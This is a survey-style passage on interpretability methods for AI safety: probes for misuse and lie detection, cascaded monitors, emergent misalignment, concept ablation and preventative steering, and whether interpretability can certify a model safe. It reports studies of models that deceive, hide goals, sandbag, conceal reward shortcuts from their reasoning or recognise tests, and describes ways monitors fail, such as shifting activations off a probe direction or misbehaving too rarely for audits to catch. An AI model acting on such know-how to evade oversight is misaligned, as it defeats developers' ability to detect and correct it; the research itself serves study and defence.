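Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer is tricky. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by how strongly the probe already suspects harm there:

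weight_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_i)

where z_t is the probe's score before the sigmoid function, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over the whole exchange. If an exchange had only three scores, −2, −2 and 3, the weights would be about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. Training would then depend almost entirely on the last of them. In a harmless exchange, the same rule makes a confident false alarm very costly.

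Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours trying to get around the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous system. Skilled attackers can still evade monitors like these, and a model that knew what its monitor detects might also be able to.

The drop in false alarms is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the original paper. But their own version of the old system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and a cascade of two language models, with no probe, refused 0.036%. So the probe mainly reduced compute, to about an eighth of that cascade's, and probably improved detection. It seems to have helped detection because its mistakes were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's mistakes than another language model's were. The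 probe is one of the field's clearest examples of useful engineering in Casper's sense.

### Why a probe needs a second stage

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare enough. Suppose a company screens 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain sabotage, with a probe that catches 95% of sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 95 transcripts that contain sabotage and 99,999 that don't. Only about one flag in 1,050 is real, so the company would need enough staff to review about 100,000 transcripts to find those 95.

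Now suppose a language model rereads the flagged transcripts, passing on 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 bad transcripts and 1,000 harmless ones remain, so one in 12 is real, and people could read them all. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless inputs that reach the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the second monitor costs as much as the main model itself, the total is 0.1% + 0.01 · 100% = 1.1%. Google DeepMind hopes to use probes in this way for scheming and sabotage too, as a first layer of defence.

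The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same strange transcripts, the second stage removes fewer false alarms. Either way, it can't recover the five bad transcripts that the probe missed.

A probe can have a high AUROC, the figure researchers usually report, and still perform badly at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on that model's activations to detect when the agents had falsified something. In one test, the AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8% of the bad transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Because these rates are per turn, longer transcripts are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a harmless transcript with 50 turns would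 have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one at the 1% rate (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

### Detecting lies

Safety researchers would most like to detect lies that the text doesn't reveal, unlike a request for attack code, which another model could find by reading. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They instructed a language model to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others, followed both instructions with the same simple facts, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains, they then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceived spontaneously. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss.

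Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of AISI replicated the work for *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

Both numbers are informative only to the extent that the examples were really deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system acts in order to give someone a false belief, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum that plays dead doesn't meet this definition because it is following an instinct.

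It can be very hard to tell which of these a model resembles. For example, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. Its summaries could be identical whether it had planned to fool the monitor or had just developed a habit of writing harshly about certain people.

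Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured the President that everything was secure. The test counts this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. The same objection applies to the trading-bot scenario, because its prompt also gives the model an elaborate character to play.

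A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop saying so. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, then it wasn't lying.

Researchers can avoid having to establish a model's intent by detecting any statement the model knows to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can also label a transcript as deceptive when the chain of thought contains a plan to deceive. This works for many current models, but it labels deception as honest when the plan doesn't appear in the chain of thought, which is where developers would need a probe most.

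### Better labels and worse results

Cooney and colleagues needed models that lied and whose beliefs they could check, so they trained 13 model organisms that wrote about a secret in their chain of thought and denied it in their answers. One model's secret was that the user was a woman. When asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender, but it used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

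The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie in the prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe like Goldowsky-Dill's | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

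A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This comparison is unfair to the probes because the researchers had kept only lies visible in the chain of thought, but the probes' drop is still serious. The follow-up probe did well (0.85) when the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt instead of training it in, so training seems to have caused its drop. Goldowsky-Dill's probe did badly in both versions, which suggests that it doesn't transfer to this kind of secret.

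This may be partly because these probes learned to detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes on questions such as 7 + 6, with an instruction to answer in square brackets. It compared the scores for "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, and "[11]", which follows the instruction but is wrong. Seven of the probes tended to rate "[11]" as more truthful, and the eighth gave inverted results on other tests. Lying usually goes against a model's training, so a probe can learn to detect disobedience and still look like a lie detector on ordinary examples.

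They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther. When true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, the version of Goldowsky-Dill's probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than chance. A new probe reached 0.98. Its training data included questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues expect more such confusions to remain. On one newer model, the "did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for known confusions but still scored 0.17 when the model played characters.

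### More data

The strongest positive result so far is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers suspected that earlier probes had simply been trained on too little data, with too little variety, so they collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Nearly all the lies contradict either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, which let the researchers label them without knowing what a particular model believed.

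The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents doing routine work with a harmful side task. After each action, the software adds the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was bigger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the agent with the largest gap, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. Accuracy was still rising when they ran out of training data.

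This is good evidence that probes can compete with language models at detecting sabotage, and they cost far less. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the 1% threshold using the same transcripts on which they measured the catch rate, which a company can't do in real use. Some of the strongest commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The agents were also told to carry out the side task, so none chose sabotage on its own.

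*Telling FIBS* also covers lies that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript. Earlier detectors had done poorly on such lies in a 2025 benchmark, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones, using seven of Cooney's model organisms and a new one. The AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two that concealed the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately underperformed at maths.

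These results are much better than Cooney's, but a simpler method did just as well. The method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the researchers' most flexible probe. Anyone with access to the output probabilities can use it without reading the activations.

When its prompt said the user was a business customer, the new model organism steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. Perhaps the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, an auditor who tested only the free version would find nothing,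 even with a perfect lie detector.

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a single detector of all deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and got much better results by matching them to particular kinds of deception. The success of FIBS suggests that a broad enough dataset can bring some of the same improvement, but checking whether a dataset is broad enough requires examples of the deception that matters.

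The most natural lies in these studies are Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, which no interpretability researcher planted. In Hollinsworth's tests, the probes distinguished clearly false answers from clearly true ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. But these answers may be trained reflexes rather than deliberate lies. They were also easy to label, because a model from another company could supply the facts.

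Security experts can label thousands of prompts for misuse by judging whether each one seeks help with an attack. They can't label deception this way when a capable model decides by itself to mislead its developers and writes nothing down about it. Even in the hidden-goal tests in *Telling FIBS*, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the chain of thought. A probe might also catch the lies they left out, but they had no labels to test this.

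## Using model internals to change what training teaches

Monitors look for bad behaviour that a model has already learned. Developers could also use a model's internals earlier, to influence what it learns. Much of the research on this concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on ordinary programming requests, paired with answers that contained hidden security holes. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the model learned to write insecure code, but it also expressed racist and sexist views and suggested self-harm when people asked about everyday life.

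Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on insecure code raised this to 4%, and training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice raised it to 20–26%. The effect can be stronger in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%.

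A company can't count on spotting harmful fine-tuning data beforehand, because the harm in each answer can be subtle and customers may supply the data. Google DeepMind therefore suggests a proxy task: change what a model learns from fine-tuning without changing the training data or the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For example, the model might learn to write insecure code but stay well behaved otherwise. Such a model wouldn't be useful in itself, but producing it on purpose would show that developers can control how broadly a model generalises from its training data. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that making a model behave badly in general takes a smaller change to its weights than making it behave badly on only one task, which may be why training tends to produce the general behaviour.

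### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the unwanted concept away from the model while it learns. The developer first finds directions that represent the concept. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this requires training an SAE for each model and having people interpret its features. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the original data, but removes the part of each activation vector that lies along those directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the formula is

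h′ = h − (h·u)u

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·u = 2 and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing is left along u, since h′·u = 0.8·0.6 − 0.6·0.8 = 0. The later layers have to make predictions without the concept, so strengthening it can't reduce the loss. CAFT also removes the direction from the gradients that training sends back through the network. The model has to fit the data in some other way, which the developer hopes is narrower. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

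CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in both models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. In a similar experiment, Drake and Eberstadt removed a direction for a misaligned persona while fine-tuning with LoRA (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding skill. Removing a random direction as a control left misalignment at 4.4%. When they updated all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model instead of using LoRA, removing the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, which is still too high for release.

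CAFT has done less well in other tests. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in nine experiments where the training data displayed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than preventative steering did. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether CAFT reduces the traces that fine-tuning leaves in the activations of model organisms, and found only a modest reduction.

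Which direction the developer removes also matters a lot. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment went up. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced misalignment. These results contrast with earlier work, which had suggested that different kinds of bad data all strengthen much the same direction. The paper removed the directions after training, so it isn't a direct test of CAFT, but a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't assume that a direction found elsewhere will help.

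### Why adding a trait can stop a model from learning it

Preventative steering, which Chen, Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2025, deliberately makes a model more evil during training. They derive an ordinary steering vector, which they call a persona vector, from the answers a model gives when told to be evil and when told to be helpful. During fine-tuning, they add this vector to the activations at one layer with strength ε, and they remove it after training.

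A toy calculation shows why this can work. Let a be the amount of evil that the model's own weights produce, and s the amount that steering adds. Suppose the model fits the training texts best when a + s = 5, and the loss is (a + s − 5)². Training reduces the loss by moving a in the direction opposite to the derivative, 2(a + s − 5). The model starts at a = 1.

| Steering, s | Derivative at the start | a at the end of training |
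|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | −1 |
| −2 | −12 | 7 |

Without steering, training makes the model as evil as the data. If steering during training supplies exactly the difference in evil between the model and the data, the weights don't need to change to make up that difference. If it supplies more, training adjusts the weights to compensate, and the model ends up less evil than it began once the steering vector is removed.

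Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for this push in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the change in activations that would reduce the loss. A positive cosine means that this change would move activations toward the evil vector, and a negative one means that it would move them away. On evil training data the cosine was 0.0122, so training was making the model more evil. With the vector added, the cosine was −0.0214. Adding a random vector of the same length didn't flip the sign.

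They then forced the sign of the push without any steering. When they made it always point away from evil, a model trained on evil data scored 0.5 for evil answers on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 90.0 normally. When they made it always point towards evil, even harmless data produced a score of 97.7. The direction of the push therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the push along the evil vector barely protected an unsteered model (89.6), and deleting it from a steered one weakened the defence without eliminating it.

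The last row of the toy table also has a real counterpart. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model *away* from the misaligned persona during training, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. This is one experiment, but the result is what we would expect if training adjusts the weights to restore whatever the steering removes.

### What preventative steering costs

Grant and colleagues also trained the model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Ideally, it would learn to write in capitals without becoming evil. Steering at ε = 2 reduced the share of letters it wrote in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. At that strength, steering cut the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 on their most evil data. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. Steering was less effective against hallucination, the invention of false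 facts, and only reduced that score from 99.3 to 86.0.

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most useful independent comparison. They measured how often the fine-tuned models misbehaved on general questions and how often they showed the narrow flaw taught by the data. The table also includes an alternative method that doesn't use model internals and instead mixes 5% of carefully selected harmless data into the training set.

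| Training data | General misbehaviour: no defence | Steering | Selected data | Narrow flaw: no defence | Steering | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |

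Steering reduced general misbehaviour by 96.6% on average, but on three of the four datasets it also prevented much of the narrow learning. A company would probably not mind if its model failed to learn bad legal advice, but this means steering fully solved DeepMind's proxy task only for code. On harmless tasks such as answering questions in Faroese, steering did no damage and may have helped. Learning of the capitals probably suffered because the model had to learn them from the same examples as the evil behaviour.

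In reinforcement learning, however, preventative steering kept the model from improving. Without steering, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with strong steering it fell to 38.3%. One likely reason is that the model practised maths only with an evil vector added and was then tested without it.

### A probe as the reward

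Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, wants developers to design models deliberately instead of collecting data and hoping for good results. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* lists richer control over training as one of its aims. Goodfire's researchers have tried this on hallucination. Rewarding a model for accuracy is usually expensive because someone has to check every claim in a long answer, typically by running a large model that searches the web.

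Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Suppose the model gets the year of a court ruling wrong. The training works as follows:

1. One probe finds the stretch of text that makes a factual claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If it looks false, the model has to decide whether to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
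3. A further probe, trained to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, estimates whether the response has dealt with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by two scores for whether the response is readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Over the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,064.

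Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 points came from inserting its withdrawals and corrections into the text as it wrote, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the errors that those withdrawals and corrections resolved. The full system also wrote 32 candidate responses to each suspected error and used the probes to help choose one. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted into the text hallucinated roughly 31% less. The probes were very useful, but much of their benefit came from catching errors while the model was running, not from changing what training taught.

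The side effects were small. The trained model made as many factual claims as before (about 63 per answer), so it hadn't just become vague. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. The comparison with a simpler method, having Gemma grade its own work in words, is less complete. The probes chose better corrections by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. But the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma wasn't, so the labels may explain part of the difference. Gemini also judged the final results, which favours probes trained to match its verdicts.

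### The case for better data

DeepMind's team, which is enthusiastic about using internals in training, calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline. The table above bears this out. Kaczér and colleagues selected their extra data with a simple score. For each ordinary question and answer, they computed the loss L₁ under a well-behaved model and the average loss L₂ under several misaligned ones:

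score = (L₂ − L₁) / (L₁ + a small constant)

If L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than a good model does, so training on it should counteract misalignment. The selection excluded refusals, which otherwise dominated it and made the models less coherent. The misaligned models came from datasets other than the one being defended against, so the method didn't require knowing the new flaw in advance.

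This reduced general misbehaviour by 94.3%, nearly as much as steering, and left the narrow learning intact. Under reinforcement learning, where steering failed badly, mixing in randomly chosen harmless data gave maths accuracy of 91.3% or more. The steered models wrote more coherently, but for emergent misalignment as it stands, a developer would struggle to justify steering over a 5% larger dataset.

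Some alternatives are even simpler. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping fine-tuning early, which its researchers tested on models from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. This doesn't always work, since one of the largest models still behaved like a fully trained one when people tried to provoke it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the developer achieves something like preventative steering by telling the model to misbehave during training and dropping the instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. But the instruction can act as a hidden trigger. In Riché's experiments, misbehaviour could return when the prompt said "You are not a malicious, evil assistant."

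The best argument for using internals is that some flaws are hard to fix with data or prompts. DeepMind's example is a model that behaves well in training but badly in the real world. Better training examples may not help because the model already does well on those, so a developer would have to change the reasons it does well.

Riché and colleagues trained a model on French written in a cipher, hoping that it would learn the French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't yet write the cipher when told to. It also failed for hate speech, which the model refused to produce. Preventative steering worked in both cases. So did their own method, which trains a small add-on to the weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches it while the model learns the real task, and then removes it. These are artificial tasks, and nobody compared the methods with carefully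 selected extra data, but the results show that steering with a vector can induce a trait when a prompt can't.

### Whether training spoils the signal

A more worrying objection is that developers who train a model to get a good score from a lie detector can't then use that score to check whether the training worked. The score improves whether the model stops lying or learns to lie in a way that the detector misses.

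Google found an example of this with written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's chain of thought. Shortcuts here are ways of earning a high reward without doing the task properly. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

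| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by more than half while the problem was getting worse, so anyone relying on them would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

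Training might spoil an internal signal less easily than written reasoning, because a model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do what the sentence described, but it can't so easily leave out activations that it needs to compute its answer. However, an ordinary probe reads only one direction among thousands. Take a probe with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1.5, and suppose that the first entry of the activation vector carries the harmful plan. The activations (2, −1) give a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. If training changes them to (2, 6), the score falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18. Later layers can still use the plan, but the probe no longer flags it.

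Prasad and colleagues made this trick impossible by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma that read the trained model's text. The model could still have learned to write text that fooled the frozen copy, but it apparently didn't, because Gemini's verdicts showed real improvement. It apparently didn't rearrange its own activations either, since the reward probes worked as well on them as on the frozen copy's. This result is encouraging and differs in an important way from Google's case, but the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say further optimisation could plausibly change the result.

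CAFT and preventative steering don't reward the model for a good score on a detector, so they create less pressure to evade detection, but they can still make a measurement unreliable. After preventative steering, the model in Grant's study had lower activations along the evil vector than the original Qwen, although its answers still scored 33 out of 100 for evil. A monitor based on that vector would have rated the steered model as safer than the original. Steering during training prevents some of the learning but also shifts the monitor's reading, so a developer who trains with a vector shouldn't use the same vector to check the outcome.

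An obvious precaution is to use separate signals for training and testing. Prasad and colleagues did this in part, since they never trained the model to satisfy the probes that flag suspicious claims. Those probes still worked reasonably well after training. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, though they missed over 40% of the hallucinations. But two probes for the same property may rely on much the same information, so training against one could also make the other less reliable.

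### From small experiments to production training

Most of these results come from training a small add-on to an open model's weights on a few thousand examples. Frontier companies train for far longer and use much more reinforcement learning, so when a method blocks one route to misbehaviour, there is far more pressure on the model to find another. DeepMind's team expects all such methods to fail if that pressure is strong enough. It is most optimistic about cases where two solutions fit the data about equally well and a small intervention can determine which one the model learns.

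The limited evidence on longer training supports that caution. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model whenever fine-tuning strengthens SAE features linked to misalignment. The method compares each feature with its activation in a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the harmless direction are not penalised. Misalignment could still return with prolonged training. Grant and colleagues found that the model became incoherent when they kept forcing the direction of the training signal for more than one epoch (a pass through the data).

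Frontier developers have used parts of this approach. Wang and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found a small set of SAE features in OpenAI's GPT-4o that accounted for emergent misalignment, and used them to steer a model after training. MacDiarmid's result comes from production training, but it used a prompt rather than changes to activations. Neither shows that changing activations during production training is worth the effort. Training software for large models isn't built for this, and DeepMind's team thinks a method would need significant success before a company rebuilt its systems for it. A convincing case would be a long reinforcement learning run in which changing activations prevented a serious flaw that data selection and inoculation prompting had failed to prevent, without making the model worse at its task. Kaczér and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning test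 of preventative steering, and the model didn't learn the maths.

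## Interpretability as evidence that a model is safe

A developer that has audited, monitored and retrained a model still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed basing such decisions partly on something like a brain scan. Researchers would examine a finished model's internals, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would then train the model to fix these problems and scan it again to see whether the training had worked, as a doctor repeats an MRI after prescribing a drug.

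### The 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal, as Amodei put it, was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's personal forecast was slower. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The goal was urgent because Amodei thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

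It is hard to say what would count as reaching Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most of a model's problems. Measuring the share detected requires a count of all the problems, including those nobody has found. Amodei also didn't say what detection rate or false-alarm rate would be "reliable".

Under any reasonable interpretation of the goal, though, the field was still far from it in December 2026. The tools have improved a lot since the essay, notably with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). But in AuditBench, an AI investigator did no better on average with white-box tools than with no extra tools. When Anthropic studied why Mythos 5 had attacked real companies, it called the evidence from activations inconclusive on its own. In both cases the investigators already knew that something was wrong, whereas a scan has to work on a model that seems fine.

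### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Amodei wants to look inside models mainly because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive. His essay compares testing for deception with asking people whether they are terrorists. You might learn something from the answers, but you wouldn't rely on them.

Behavioural tests have a limit even when the model isn't hiding anything. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

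(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a model with a million conversations a day could fail 300 times a day. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in ten million.

A model could also exploit this limit. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, considers a model that does something harmful so rarely that auditors will probably miss it. A model that did so once in 100,000 times would have about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Mythos Preview did worse than two earlier models, which succeeded only when they had an obvious source of randomness or a suggested method.

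More fundamentally, the bound applies only to situations like those tested. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails in all of them. Its overall failure rate is then 1%, more than 30 times the bound, and more testing on the old situations would not reveal it. The same problem arises when a model recognises tests, because it can behave well in all of them and still fail in real use.

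### What evidence from inside would have to add

Finding nothing dangerous in a scan of a model is evidence that the model is safe only if the scan would probably have found a dangerous mechanism if there were one. Doctors know how often an MRI misses a tumour because they later learn which patients had one. Interpretability researchers can measure how often a tool misses flaws they have planted, but not how often it misses flaws that develop on their own.

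The researchers also need to run the scan on the right inputs. Activations exist only while a model is processing something, so a scan of activations shares some of the weakness of a behavioural test. For example, one model organism wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Investigators who read its activations only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have been studying a model that was writing secure code.

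Anthropic distinguishes between coherent misalignment, which influences most of what a model does, and context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only in rare situations. It expects its audits to be better at finding the coherent kind, because more inputs would reveal it. A model with a narrow flaw might pass even adversarial tests because it behaves well in nearly every situation. Its activations in those situations may be normal too.

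Analyzing the weights avoids this problem in principle, since they are the same for every input. But a dangerous mechanism could still be in a part of the network that nobody has understood. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3%. If a deceptive mechanism used 50 features, and researchers had found a random 3% of all features, the chance that they had missed all 50 would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. The real chance of missing the mechanism could be higher, since SAEs tend to learn common concepts before rare ones, and researchers could find a feature without noticing that it belongs to something dangerous.

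It is much easier to show that a mechanism exists in a model than to show that it is absent. One well-tested finding can overturn a claim that a model is safe. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without mentioning this in its output, so Anthropic could no longer treat the lack of such mentions as a sign that the model was unaware. Showing that a mechanism is absent requires a known detection rate, broad coverage of inputs, and some reason to think that the unexplained part of the network is harmless. No current method provides all of these for a frontier model.

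### Nanda's objection, and what imperfect evidence is worth

In a May 2025 post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. The post responds to the common argument that interpretability is the only reliable way to catch a deceptive model, because such a model can fake good behaviour. Nanda agreed that behaviour can mislead and didn't expect black-box methods to be highly reliable, but argued that interpretability wouldn't reliably find deception either. Its tools make errors that are hard to measure without ground truth, and a very capable model might learn to represent its plans in ways the tools don't detect. Showing that deception is absent would also require a far more complete account of the network than anyone has.

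Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. They ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Their argument is compatible with the argument that interpretability isn't good enough to provide a high level of assurance. If both are right, nobody can currently provide that assurance, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for companies that are already using very capable models.

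The best reply to Nanda's pessimism is largely Nanda's own argument that an unreliable method can still improve the odds. How much it helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of those of other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 60%. Together they miss 18% if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if the check misses every model the tests miss.

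| How the misses are related | Dangerous models that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.30 · 0.60 = 18% |
| The internal check misses 95% of the models that fool the behavioural tests | 0.30 · 0.95 = 28.5% |

An internal check that catches only two fifths of unsafe models still removes two fifths of the risk left by another check if their misses are independent, but it adds almost nothing if both miss the same models.

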